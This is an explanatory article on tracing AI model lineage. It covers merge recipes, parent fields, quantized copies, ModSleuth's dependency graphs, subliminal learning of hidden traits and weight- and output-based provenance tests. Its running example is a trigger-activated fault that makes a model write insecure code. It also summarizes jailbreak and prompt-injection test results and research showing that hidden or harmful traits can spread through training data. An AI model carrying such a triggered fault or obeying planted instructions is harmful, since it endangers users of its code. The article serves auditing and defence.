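This is far more than the parent field could hold. The main gap is that it doesn't identify the parents' exact checkpoints. If the owner of NeuBeagle-7B replaced its weights, someone who followed the recipe would get a different model and might not know why. The missing tool version is a smaller problem and would be easy to fix. PyPI's entry for Arcee's *mergekit* has a version number, 0.1.4, and a SHA-256 hash for each of its two files, so the merging tool is easier to identify exactly than the models people merge with it.

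Other recipes leave out more. The tutorial's recipe for Daredevil-7B uses DARE but has no seed. It keeps 53% of the changes, so two runs with independent random draws would differ on about half of the changes. The two models would probably behave alike, but their hashes wouldn't match, so nobody could confirm the recipe by comparing files. *Adapting Language-Specific LLMs to a Reasoning Model in One Day* (2025) includes a recipe that lists one parent only as "SFT-v1", a name that doesn't lead to any repository. In *Liceron-SecOps-Model*, Yukendiran gives the base of a cybersecurity model as a folder path on Kaggle, a site where people run code online. The path at least contains "qwen2.5" and "7b", so a reader can guess the base.

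Mixing proportions can also vary by layer. In the tutorial's slerp recipe for NeuralPipe-7B, the second parent's share of the attention weights (which control how the model relates words to one another) follows the values 0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 from the first layer to the last, and mergekit fills in the layers between. In another large group of weights, the share follows 1, 0.5, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. Both curves average 0.5, so a record that described the model as half one parent and half the other would be right on average, but it would miss that the first layer's attention weights come entirely from one parent and the last layer's entirely from the other. Bin Adil and Aamir recovered these curves from the finished model, but anyone with the recipe can read them directly.

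Mergekit generates a model card, which the user can edit or replace. The tutorial uses its own card template, which can mislead anyone tracing lineage or licences. The template lists the parents' names among the card's tags instead of in the parent field, and it sets the licence to Apache 2.0 whatever the parents' licences are. For some merges, it also omits the base model from the list of models used.

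Some parent models may never have had a model card. Arcee's *mergekit* describes a tool that can run several merges in sequence, feeding the output of one into the next. If the maker publishes only the final model, the intermediate models have no repository for the parent field to point to. The full recipe would still show how they were made, if the maker published every stage.

Even so, merges are easier to document than fine-tunes. A fine-tune depends on its training data, and most of the fine-tunes in Chen's sample didn't name theirs. The recipe for a merge can fit in a file of a few hundred bytes.

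### Sixty-five parents and a chain of 40 models

The most parents Chen and colleagues found on one model card was 65, for BAHAMUTH-PURGED-3.2-1B, a merge of many versions of Llama 3.2. If its maker had averaged all 65 equally, each would have contributed about 1.5% of every weight.

The second-ranked model, also with 65 declared parents, is a quantized copy of the first. A quantized copy has only one parent, the model whose weights were rounded, so its maker presumably copied the original's card. Three of the ten models with the most declared parents appear from their names to be quantized copies. A search for descendants would still find them, but it would list them as merges of dozens of models and would not show the one they came from.

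Parent counts can also exaggerate how varied a merge is. Bin Adil and Aamir compared how each of Monarch-7B's three parents differs from their common base, and found a correlation of 0.987 between the differences for two of the parents. Those two are almost the same model, so a fault in one would probably be in the other, and together they make up most of the merge.

The longest chain in Chen's data runs from Cohere's language model Command R to command-r-1-layer. The study gives its length as 40 and classes every step as fine-tuning, but model cards in the chain describe merges. To make *command-r-39-layer*, Citaman merged Command R with itself, using slerp to blend each pair of adjacent layers, which reduced the 40 layers to 39. The cards for *command r 38 layer* and *command r 2 layer* give the same recipe, applied each time to the previous model. The repository for the last model, *command-r-1-layer*,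 has the tag "Merge".

No step in the chain seems to have involved training. Hugging Face still lists the first step's model as a fine-tune, probably because the platform inferred the relation from the single parent. Chen and colleagues concluded that repeated fine-tuning drives the deepest chains, since it dominated six of the ten longest, but that count falls to five when this chain is reclassified.

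The chain also has 39 steps rather than 40, because Chen's chain lengths evidently count models, not the steps between them. For example, merges make up 81.48% of the operations in a chain listed with length 28, which matches 22 out of 27. The average length of six probably means five steps, so the earlier estimate for a complete record of an average chain rises from about 10% to 15%.

### How 2.4% of models can dominate nearly half the chains

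Chen and colleagues counted 12,799 merges, or 2.4% of all derived models. Merging was the most frequent operation in 48.5% of chains, fine-tuning in 45.4%, and quantization in 6.1%. These figures are compatible because the first counts models and the others count chains, which are routes through the graph.

A chain is one route from an original model to a model without recorded descendants. A merge inherits every route that leads to its parents, so merging merges multiplies the number of routes. Suppose ten people each merge the same ten base models in different proportions, and an eleventh person merges the ten results. A route can start at any of the ten base models and pass through any of the ten first merges, so 11 merges produce 100 routes. If 100 other people each fine-tune some other base model once, they also produce 100 routes, but with 100 models. Across both groups, merges are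 about 10% of the derived models but appear in half of the routes.

People build merges on top of merges. The program automerger, described in *A brief analysis of automerger data, feat. SLERP and DARE-TIES LLM merging*, picks two models at random from the top 20 of a public leaderboard and merges them. If either one is already a merge, the new model inherits all of its routes back to base checkpoints.

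The 48.5% figure is less precise than it looks. The mislabelled Command R models count as fine-tunes, and a quantized copy with 65 borrowed parents adds dozens of routes that don't exist. It is also unclear how ties were handled. E's model has one fine-tune, one merge and one quantization behind it, so it has no dominant operation, yet the three published shares add up to 100%.

The number of derived models usually matters more than the number of routes to them. If A wants to warn the owners of derived models, it has to contact each owner once, however many routes lead to their model. The number of routes matters for explaining how a fault reached a model. In the diamond-shaped graph above, proving that B trained the fault away wouldn't rule it out in C's merge, because it could also have come through D.

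Merges are also much more common in some model families than in others. They make up 18% of the operations in the Mistral-7B-v0.1 family but only 0.01% in the family of DistilBERT, an older and much smaller language model. A lab whose model is often merged will have a far more tangled family to search.

### Whether a fault passes from parent to child

Ancestry would be most useful if it predicted behaviour. Chen and colleagues tested whether it does on 105 parent–child links, mainly between popular models. Of the links, 75 were to fine-tunes (including adapters), 12 were to quantized copies of four models at three levels of precision, and 18 were between eight merges and their parents.

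Each parent and child model was tested for hallucination, jailbreaks and prompt injection. The hallucination test checked whether 10,000 responses based on news articles were faithful to the articles. The jailbreak test used 520 attempts to get harmful answers that a model should refuse. The prompt injection test used 4,900 cases in which a text contained planted instructions meant to divert the model from its task. The table shows how much the fine-tuned models' failure rates differed from their parents', in percentage points.

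| What the maker trained | Links | Hallucination: median (range) | Jailbreaks: median (range) | Prompt injection: median (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, on labelled examples | 19 | −6 (−21 to +7) | −3 (−15 to +36) | +22 (+16 to +36) |
| A small set of weights, as in an adapter | 16 | 0 (−1 to 0) | −4 (−9 to +1) | 0 (−8 to +3) |
| Other or unclear | 40 | 0 | −2 | +11 |

Models fine-tuned by training only a small set of weights behaved much like their parents, apart from some outliers on prompt injection. Full fine-tuning made models clearly more vulnerable to prompt injection. According to the study, full fine-tuning also often increases jailbreaks, but the median model resisted them slightly better than its parent, so this is true of only some of the models. The printed formula for the hallucination score counts faithful responses, although a higher score is meant to be worse.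 This is probably a misprint, but if the scores were calculated that way, the signs in the hallucination column should be reversed.

Copies quantized to 8 or 4 bits mostly stayed close to the original. At 2 bits, hallucination tended to rise, especially in the two smallest models, while jailbreaks and prompt injection often succeeded less. A badly degraded model may fail to follow harmful instructions simply because it follows instructions poorly, so fewer successful attacks don't necessarily mean the model is safer.

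The merges were the hardest to predict. Averaging two models' weights evidently doesn't average their behaviour, since the merges' failure rates were seldom near the average of their parents' rates and were usually close to those of either the best or the worst parent. In two of the eight groups, the merge hallucinated about as little as its better parent, and in another, almost as much as its worst. If one parent gave in to 10% of jailbreaks and the other to 60%, the merge would probably give in to close to 10% or close to 60%, and there would be no way to tell which from the parents' scores.

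Merges with the same two models in the parent field can also perform differently depending on the merge method. Goddard and colleagues merged a medical model, Meditron-7B, with the chat version of Llama 2 using several methods and ran the results through six tests of medical and general knowledge. The slerp merge beat both parents on all six, while the DARE-TIES merge scored between them on all six.

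Some problems do pass through merges, or at least people who make merges expect them to. The merge built in the tutorial topped a leaderboard for models of its size, but the tutorial warns that the score was probably inflated because some of the models behind it had trained on the test questions. It advises merging only models that aren't merges themselves, which users can do only if they know the parents' history.

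Chen's results are a limited guide to A's security hole. They cover only eight merges and four quantized families, and most of the tests compared only direct parents and children, though the researchers report that the same patterns held in most cases across six longer chains. More importantly, the tests measured general tendencies, whereas A's fault appears only when a request contains a certain phrase. A model could therefore match its parent's scores on all three tests after losing the fault, or score quite differently and still have it.

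A fault in an ancestor is therefore a reason to test its descendants, but how strongly it suggests that they share the fault depends on how they were derived. It makes sense to assume that an adapter or an 8-bit copy has the fault until a test shows otherwise. A full fine-tune or a merge may well have it too, but nobody should report that without checking. A clean ancestor doesn't guarantee a clean descendant, because full fine-tuning often made models more vulnerable to prompt injection.

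In A's case, the check takes little work because A knows the phrase. It can send the same requests to B's, C's and D's models and see which ones write the insecure code. If C's merge does, E should stop using its 8-bit copy while it runs the test itself.

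## Models that shape others without passing on their weights

Suppose company B fine-tunes lab A's checkpoint for customer service. B uses a large commercial model to write 10,000 practice conversations, a second model to remove the rude ones, and a third to score the checkpoint's replies during training. All three affect how B's model talks to customers, but none passes on any weights, so B's model card can correctly name `lab-a/base-7b` as the only parent without mentioning them.

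### Which links change the weights

*Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) divides such links into two kinds. A direct dependency is a model or dataset that affects another model's training or weights. An indirect dependency influences the developers' decisions without entering training. Most of the examples below come from this study.

| What the upstream model does | Example | Does it change the weights? |
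|---|---|---|
| Writes training examples | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and two other models wrote maths problems and solutions that Nvidia used to train Nemotron 3 Super | Yes |
| Rewrites existing text | Qwen3-30B-A3B rephrased web pages for an Nvidia training dataset | Yes |
| Filters training examples | A scoring model derived from Llama 3 helped select examples for Hugging Face's SmolLM2 | Yes |
| Scores answers during training | Qwen3-32B judged answers that had no checkable solution while the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained a version of Olmo 3 | Yes |
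| Grades finished versions | A developer asks a model to compare two trial versions of a chatbot | Only through the developer's choice |
| Supplies a method | SmolLM3's developers used a training technique similar to one in Llama 3 | Only through the developers' choice |

Distillation belongs in the first row when the student trains on text the teacher generated. In another form of distillation, the student trains on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next word. Both forms change the student's weights.

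"Judge" can mean either a model that scores answers during training, also called a reward model, or one that grades finished versions. The phrase "judged by Qwen3-32B" on a card therefore doesn't establish whether Qwen3-32B affected the weights. The distinction is also less firm than it appears in the table, because a judge that compares two finished checkpoints may determine which one the public gets, even though it changes neither.

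Direct dependencies include upstream ones, such as the data used to train a filter that helped choose a model's training data. Adhikesaven and colleagues leave out ordinary citations, models used only for comparison, and vague statements such as "following common practice".

### How ModSleuth follows the links

Adhikesaven and colleagues built a system called ModSleuth to trace these links through public documents. It runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, and works in four steps:

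1. It gathers a release's official documents, such as technical reports, model and dataset cards, code and announcements, and sorts them into batches by topic.
2. It lists the models and datasets they mention, with each name exactly as written and the passage it came from. It then works out which names refer to the same artifact.
3. It reads each batch again and builds the links. Each link names two artifacts, describes what one did for the other and includes the passages that support it. ModSleuth rejects links without evidence, combines duplicates and flags contradictions for a further check, if necessary by a person.
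4. It takes each model or dataset it has found and repeats the process for that one.

Names cause much of the difficulty. A paper may refer to "Olmo 3 32B", while other documents name `Olmo-3-32B-Think` or `Olmo-3-1125-32B`. If ModSleuth treated these as one model, it would lose the difference between two checkpoints. If it treated them as three unrelated models, it would split up links that belong together. It therefore arranges them by how specific they are, in what the researchers call an identity lattice:

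```text
Olmo 3
└── Olmo 3, 32B
    ├── Olmo-3-32B-Think
    └── Olmo-3-1125-32B
```

When a paper names only "Olmo 3 32B" as the source of some data, the record links the data to the middle level. Someone who later found a fault in `Olmo-3-32B-Think` could then see that the data might be affected and that the paper doesn't give enough detail to be sure. Hugging Face's parent field has no middle level.

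### Results on four releases

The researchers chose four releases with unusually good documentation. They compared ModSleuth with four general AI systems, each of which had to do the whole task from a single prompt.

| Release | Developer | Verified links from ModSleuth | Most from any other system | Longest chain in ModSleuth's graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Ai2 | 305 | 91 | 8 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia | 613 | 156 | 5 |
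| DR Tulu | Ai2 | 44 | 46 | 2 |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 98 | 77 | 3 |

ModSleuth found 1,060 verified links in total, while the best of the other systems found 314. Its advantage came mostly from the two releases with the most complicated training. For DR Tulu, a model for writing research reports, a single prompt did slightly better than ModSleuth.

"Verified" means that another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read the evidence, searched the web and agreed with the link. Unlike Chen's hand check of parent fields, the study gives no precision or recall, so nobody knows how many of the 1,060 links are wrong or how many are missing. Adhikesaven and colleagues tried to list every link by hand, but after many hours they didn't have a reasonably full list for even one model. They also acknowledge that ModSleuth and its checker both rely on Claude and could make the same mistakes. The links are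 still good leads, and each comes with a passage that a person can look up.

A wider count adds links that ModSleuth found while investigating other artifacts upstream of the four releases. It contains 1,654 verified links, which a newer Claude model checked:

| Type of link | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A dataset used in training | 813 | 49% |
| A model or dataset used to produce, filter or otherwise prepare training data | 350 | 21% |
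| Weights passed on through further training, merging or quantization | 28 | 2% |
| Indirect links | 463 | 28% |

Hugging Face's parent field could express only the 28 links in the third row. The count treats all links alike, so it doesn't show that weights are a minor part of lineage. A starting checkpoint supplies every weight a fine-tune begins with, while one filter among dozens may only have removed some web pages.

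### From Llama 3 to SmolLM3

One chain in the results connects SmolLM3, a small language model from Hugging Face, to Meta's Llama 3. Tracing it takes three cards:

- SmolLM3's card lists a dataset called FineMath among its training sources.
- FineMath's card explains that a classifier, a small model that sorts texts, selected mathematical pages from the web.
- The classifier's card says that its makers trained it on scores from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which had rated pages for educational value.

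The classifier learned from Llama's ratings which pages to keep, and SmolLM3 was trained on those pages. SmolLM3 contains none of Llama's weights, and in this chain it wasn't trained on text that Llama wrote. SmolLM3's card doesn't list Llama as a source.

The link could matter because Llama 3's licence prohibits using Llama or "any output or results" from it to improve other large language models, apart from Llama 3 and its derivatives. Adhikesaven and colleagues call it an open question whether this clause covers ratings used to train a classifier. A lawyer would need to know that the chain exists before arguing either side.

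Some developers look for such chains. When Ai2 reused several published recipes for maths and code data in Olmo 3, it replaced their Llama models with Qwen models. It also used a dataset that Nvidia had made partly with Llama, but kept only reasoning examples that involved no Llama model.

### What the papers and cards left out

No single kind of document is enough to reconstruct these histories. About 60% of the links ModSleuth recorded were supported only by reports, code or other documents, not by a Hugging Face card. Nearly a quarter were supported by training code alone.

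The DR Tulu paper, for example, says in its main text that OpenAI models generated the training data. Its appendix also mentions data from ScholarQA, an Ai2 system for answering scientific questions, and ScholarQA's code uses Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. This is good evidence that Claude helped produce the data, although someone could have changed the default before the run.

The Olmo 3 paper describes one set of training data only in general terms, but dataset names in a training script show that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o produced some of it. Nvidia's published data mixture for part of Nemotron's training contains placeholders, and users have to run a separate script to fetch the missing data. The researchers say they found some links that even the models' developers hadn't known about.

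Datasets can also change after a model is trained on them. Ai2 published a copy of the data behind one Olmo 3 model and later replaced some documents in it with the word "[REMOVED]". Anyone who trains on the current copy will use slightly different data than Ai2 did.

The links can also help explain test scores. Some of Olmo 3's training prompts borrow their instructions from IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, and Ai2 also reports Olmo 3's score on IFEval. The model has therefore practised on something close to the test, though it hasn't necessarily seen the answers. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super partly on data derived from another test, SWE-bench Verified. For Nemotron-Cascade, it removed training examples that came from the same code repositories as that test, to keep the test fair.

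ModSleuth can find only links that developers have declared somewhere. If a lab used a rival's model to write training data and never mentioned it, the link won't appear. Adhikesaven and colleagues therefore call their results a lower bound and warn against comparing models by the number of links. Olmo 3 has hundreds of links partly because Ai2 publishes so much about it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

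Research on "subliminal learning" suggests that even a developer who knows which model wrote the training data can't always tell whether the data is harmless by inspecting it. Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from data that seems unrelated to the trait.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. After discarding any answer that wasn't a plain list of numbers, they fine-tuned a student on 10,000 of the rest. The student had started from the same base model as the teacher, but never saw the instruction about the animal. A control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction.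 Finally, the researchers asked both students to name their favourite animal.

The effect appeared again, though unevenly. In an extension to politicians, a Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Qwen students trained on numbers from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. Ministral showed almost no effect with any trait.

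Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect was fragile. LoRA is a common way of making adapters, and its "rank" sets the number of independent directions in which an adapter can change each block of weights. In their tests, the effect was strongest at middle ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. One student named the wolf in 50% of answers when these instructions matched the ones used in training, but in 13% when the researchers left them out.

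Later work contradicts the claim that LoRA causes the effect. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each rank and found the strongest effect at the lowest ranks. After training on about 26,000 lists from a teacher model that favored cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named the cat 87% of the time, while a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. Full fine-tuning could also pass on the preference, but it needed far more data.

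Chen and colleagues found that adapters behave much like their parents on three safety tests. Those tests didn't look for hidden traits in the training data, and Feng's results suggest that adapters may be especially prone to picking them up. So even when an adapter is close to its parent, it is still worth checking who wrote its training data.

### Why a shared base model matters

In Cloud's experiments, the effect depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model. In theory, this is because two models with the same starting weights respond to training in similar ways. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore also makes it more like the teacher in other ways. A student with different starting weights can learn to produce the same numbers without this broader change.

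Two later studies found the same limit. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tried to pass on preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between Qwen and OLMo models. In the six combinations, the student's preference never rose by more than 1.3 percentage points, and in four it fell. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill. Students learned from a Qwen teacher that had been trained to count the letters in words, using only its answers to ordinary instructions. In the version with the strongest effect, a student with the same base model improved from about 27% to 60% accuracy, while a Nemotron student scored 9.5%, about the same as before.

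But a shared base isn't strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with Pythia, a family of small models whose training is documented in detail. They counted how often a student had a stronger preference than every control student, and measured how much its preference had risen in those cases.

| What teacher and student had in common | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
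|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| The same starting weights, but training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| The same order of training data, but different starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Even the effect in the last row is larger than chance would produce, but it is tiny compared with the first row's. "Starting weights" are the random numbers a model has before any training, so two models in the second row started with the same numbers but were trained separately. Sharing a finished base model made a much bigger difference than sharing starting weights.

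The exact checkpoint can matter too. One Pythia checkpoint from partway through training passed preferences on to later checkpoints from the same run, but picked up few preferences itself. A record that identified both models only as "Pythia" would not show this difference.

The advantage of a shared base largely disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. Preferences then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings. This may be because the probabilities reveal much more than the text does. A teacher with a preference for bears can assign "bear" a higher probability even where it doesn't fit, and the effect shrank sharply when the researchers left animal names out of the training signal. Ordinary prose can also carry a preference from one model family to another, but Feng and colleagues note that such text often contains faint traces of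 the preference that a careful reader can find.

Besides tracing inherited weights, a registry's record of base checkpoints helps show where training on another model's output needs the closest checks. Suppose D's model has an unwanted habit, and B uses it to write training conversations, then deletes every conversation that shows the habit. The remaining text is more likely to pass the habit on if B's and D's models both started from A's checkpoint than if they started from unrelated models, so B should still test for it when they share that checkpoint. B can judge this risk only if it knows D's base model, and an investigator also needs to know that D's model wrote the data.

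Most of this evidence concerns harmless preferences in fairly small models. Cloud's original study also reported that harmful behaviour could pass from teacher to student, but van der Weijden and colleagues didn't repeat that part. It remains unclear how often hidden traits spread through the large, mixed datasets that companies use.

### A narrow record or a broad one

A registry could record only where a model's weights came from. Someone who has the weights of two models can often test whether one derives from the other, and a merge with a complete recipe can be rerun. The record can end at models trained from scratch, since every chain of weights leads back to them. For A's security hole, a record of weights is the right place to start, because the descendants of A's checkpoint are the most likely to have it.

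But that record would leave out Llama's part in SmolLM3, the overlap between Olmo 3's training and its tests, and the models that wrote B's practice conversations. It would also not show how much developers depend on a few suppliers. Adhikesaven and colleagues found that Qwen models had directly helped shape 167 models and datasets in their graph, and Llama models 157. If one of these models turned out to write subtly faulty code, a list of its fine-tunes would omit many of the places where that code had been used as training data.

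A broad record would include links to models used for distillation or data filtering, but readers would mostly have to trust developers to report them accurately. Comparing weights can't reveal distillation, because the student doesn't copy the teacher's weights, and a model used to filter training data leaves even less trace. Such a record could also make transparent developers look bad, since a lab that declared 300 links might face questions about licences that a secretive competitor would avoid.

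A broad record also has no obvious end. The FineMath chain could continue from Llama 3 to its training data, then to the models that filtered that data, and so on. ModSleuth's graph for one version of Olmo 3 contains 409 upstream models and datasets. It ends where the documentation runs out, though the influence may go further.

Although the chain has no end, no maker has to list all of it. Each could declare only what they used directly, and a program could follow the links from there, as Hugging Face does with parent models. This would still be work for a large lab. ModSleuth found 237 verified links one step from Nemotron 3 Super, though only 23 for SmolLM3. A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on one dataset might have two or three.

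The most practical compromise seems to be a required record of weights, plus a separate list that goes back only one step, to the models and datasets that directly affected training. Indirect links could stay in the technical report, since they are the hardest to define and the least useful to an investigator studying the weights. Existing bill-of-materials formats could hold the list. It should distinguish "none" from "not stated", because otherwise a secretive lab's model would look independent if the list were left blank.

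## Testing a claimed parent against weights and outputs

Anyone can check a declared parent if the weights of both models are available. When B's card names `lab-a/base-7b`, for example, they can download both models and test whether B's weights look like an altered copy of A's. Some tests can find a parent that the uploader left out. Others need only a model's answers, so they can be used on a product like E's even if E doesn't publish the weights. All of these tests measure similarity, so the results mean little unless we know how similar unrelated models are.

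### Why a fine-tune stays close to its parent

Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and takes a huge number of steps. A fine-tune starts with already trained weights and usually takes far fewer steps, so most of its weights end up close to their starting values.

Even long further training leaves traces of the starting point, and Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, explain why. Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour. For example, swapping two units of a network along with all their connections rearranges the numbers in the file but doesn't change the model's answers. Nothing in training pushes a model from one such arrangement to another, so the model roughly keeps the one it started with. Two labs that start from different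 random numbers end up with different arrangements, even if they train on the same data. The argument is exact only for idealized training, but Zhang and Goldstein report very strong results even for models trained on trillions of additional tokens (words or parts of words).

The simplest test is cosine similarity, which treats each model's weights as an arrow and measures whether two arrows point the same way:

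cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

The result is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Here are the four weights from the merge example, with an invented unrelated model added:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Cosine with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's checkpoint | 0.210 | −0.500 | 0.080 | 0.300 | 1 |
| B's fine-tune | 0.204 | −0.460 | 0.110 | 0.290 | 0.998 |
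| Unrelated model | −0.310 | 0.120 | 0.450 | 0.200 | −0.08 |

The products of the corresponding weights in A and B add up to 0.3686. Dividing that sum by the lengths of the two weight vectors, 0.6249 and 0.5911, gives a cosine similarity of 0.998.

A comparison of only four weights could occasionally give two unrelated models a similarity score of 0.8 by chance. With half a million weights, a chance score is typically around 0.001. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B with its 16-bit parent and got 0.998, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

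Cosine similarity works only if each weight in one file corresponds to the weight at the same position in the other. It fails if the models have different dimensions or if somebody has rearranged the weights.

### How modelDNA reaches a verdict

Bin Adil and Aamir's free tool, modelDNA, therefore combines cosine similarity with three other signals. It also downloads only part of each model. For a model with seven billion weights, which takes up about 15 gigabytes, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes in about two minutes. It can do this because a common file format starts with a list of where each block of weights is stored, and Hugging Face lets programs download parts of a file.

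The tool reads 32 runs of 16,384 neighbouring weights from each block it samples. It picks each run's position with a formula that uses only the block's role, layer and size. If two models have the same shape, the tool reads the same positions in both and can compare them weight by weight.

| Signal | What the tool compares | What it can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| Spread by layer | How widely the weights vary in each layer, plotted from the first layer to the last | Fine-tuning and long further training |
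| Small vectors | Scaling factors and offsets within each layer | Heavy training |
| Sampled weights | Cosine similarity | Fine-tuning |
| Singular values | How strongly a block of weights stretches its inputs in different directions | Reordering or rotation of the weights |

A formula turns the four signals into a probability that one model derives from the other. If the tool can't compute a signal, it uses the signal's average for unrelated pairs, so missing data doesn't make a match more likely.

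The tool has eight possible verdicts, including "exact copy", "quantized copy", "fine-tune", "likely merge" and "no match". It names a parent only if the probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports the evidence as suggestive but not conclusive. It also does not choose between two candidates from the same family if their scores are too close, as can happen with versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral-7B. Bin Adil and Aamir made it cautious because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed parent.

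### What 13 correct answers prove

The test of modelDNA used 15 models whose developers had documented the parent somewhere other than the parent field. The tool compared each model with eight candidate parents. Thirteen of the models counted towards the score, and the tool ranked the correct parent first for all 13. The lowest probability among them was 0.94, for Google's gemma-2b-it, whose missing parent link was mentioned earlier.

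Bin Adil and Aamir also assembled 107 "hard negatives", which paired models with wrong parents from other families or paired unrelated base models with each other. None reached 0.90. The highest scored 0.66, which is in the inconclusive range, although they describe that range as empty.

This is a good result, but the test is small. After 107 independent trials without an error, the true rate of false matches could be as high as 2.8%, at the 95% confidence level. The tool's database covers 37 base models, so at that rate, checking a model against all of them would produce about one false match on average. Likewise, 13 successes out of 13 are compatible with a true success rate of only 79%. Both limits assume that the pairs are independent, which they aren't, since the same few models appear in many of them. The real rates are probably much better than these limits, but showing that would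 take a far larger test. Bin Adil and Aamir say the score should be read as "no errors at this scale".

The models were also openly documented, so nobody had tried to hide where they came from.

modelDNA is less reliable at identifying how a model was made. It labelled the fine-tune Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b a quantized copy because fine-tuning had barely moved its weights, leaving a cosine of 0.9998 with its parent. The opposite mistake can happen with 4-bit copies, since rounding changes the weights about as much as a light fine-tune does. For A's security hole, this means that the tool could help find the models to test, but its label wouldn't be a safe basis for skipping a test.

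### Working out a merge's recipe

A merge has several parents, so the investigator also wants to know how much each contributed. Most merges are at least roughly weighted averages of their parents, so a sample of the merged weights is roughly the same average of the corresponding samples from the parents. Bin Adil and Aamir use least squares to estimate each candidate parent's share, choosing the shares that add up to 1 and reproduce the sample with the smallest total squared error.

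That requirement makes the calculation workable. The parents of a merge are usually almost identical, so without it, many different combinations would fit about equally well. With it, the base model that they share can be subtracted from everything:

y − x₀ ≈ β₁(x₁ − x₀) + β₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

Here y is the merge's sample, x₀ is the base model's, and x₁ and x₂ are the parents'. The β values are the parents' shares, and the base's share is 1 minus their sum. The calculation now compares only the changes from fine-tuning, which usually point in very different directions.

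For example, C averaged B's and D's models equally, and E rounded the result. Suppose the four weights in E's file are 0.30, −0.52, 0.13 and 0.30. Subtracting A's weights leaves changes of 0.09, −0.02, 0.05 and 0. The best fit gives B a share of 0.498, D a share of 0.529 and A the remaining −0.027. The true shares were 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the fit estimates each share to within three percentage points from only four rounded weights.

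Bin Adil and Aamir tried this on real merges with published recipes. For Monarch-7B, the recipe lists shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, and the fit recovered 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. For NeuralPipe-7B, whose mixture varies by layer, the recovered shares correlated with the published curves at 0.999 for the attention weights and 0.970 for the other large group. A single figure for the whole model was less informative, at 64% to 36% even though both curves average one half. This is probably because least squares gives more influence to the parts where the parents differ most.

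The tool still did not classify Monarch-7B as a merge. It does so only if the mixture removes at least 30% of the error that the best single parent leaves, and here the mixture removed about 22%. The random step in Monarch's merge method, DARE, adds noise that no mixture can explain. Lowering the threshold would risk misclassifying ordinary fine-tunes as merges, because a fine-tune can reach about 25% when the tool compares it with a sibling and an irrelevant second model.

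The method also needs a list of candidates. AlphaMonarch-7B descends from Monarch-7B, and when the list contained Monarch and two decoys, the fit correctly gave Monarch 100%. When the list contained only more distant ancestors, one of them got 44%, which doesn't correspond to any recipe. An investigator would already have to suspect both B's and D's models to work out what went into C's merge. The 37 models in the database provide little help in finding those candidates, because the ingredients of a merge are usually fine-tunes.

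### Testing a model through its answers

If E sells access to its model without publishing the weights, lab A can only query the model. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) developed a test for this situation in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*. It relies on the fact that a derived model's continuations of texts usually match its parent's more often than an unrelated model's do.

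1. The tester generates short random prompts that are hard to continue predictably. "To be or not to" would be useless, since nearly every model would answer "be".
2. The suspect model, the suspected parent and several unrelated "control" models each supply the next token for every prompt.
3. The tester counts how often the suspect agrees with the parent and with each control.
4. A statistical test checks whether the suspect agrees with the parent more than with every control, by a margin that luck in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain.

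Suppose E's model agrees with A's on 620 of 1,000 prompts, and with three controls on 510, 480 and 450. The gap between 620 and the highest control score, 510, is about five standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance, so the result counts as a match. If E's model also agreed with a fourth control on 600 prompts, the gap would be less than one standard error, and the test would provide no evidence of derivation.

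The test has no fixed pass mark, because heavy fine-tuning can greatly reduce a model's agreement with its true parent. It adjusts for the number of controls to keep the overall risk of a false match by chance at 5% or less.

This 5% doesn't account for poorly chosen controls. Two independently developed medical models may agree often because both were trained on medical data. If all the controls are general-purpose models, that agreement could look like ancestry. If one of the controls is an undisclosed derivative of A's checkpoint, its high agreement with E's model would hide the real match.

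Nikolić and colleagues tested the method on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, each with 30 million to 4 billion weights. Between 90% and 95% of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the derived models. Li, Zeng and colleagues later ran the same test on 176 models in *Witness Overlap* (2026). It found 146 of 160 true parent–child pairs and wrongly matched one of 2,400 unrelated pairs, so over 99% of its matches were correct.

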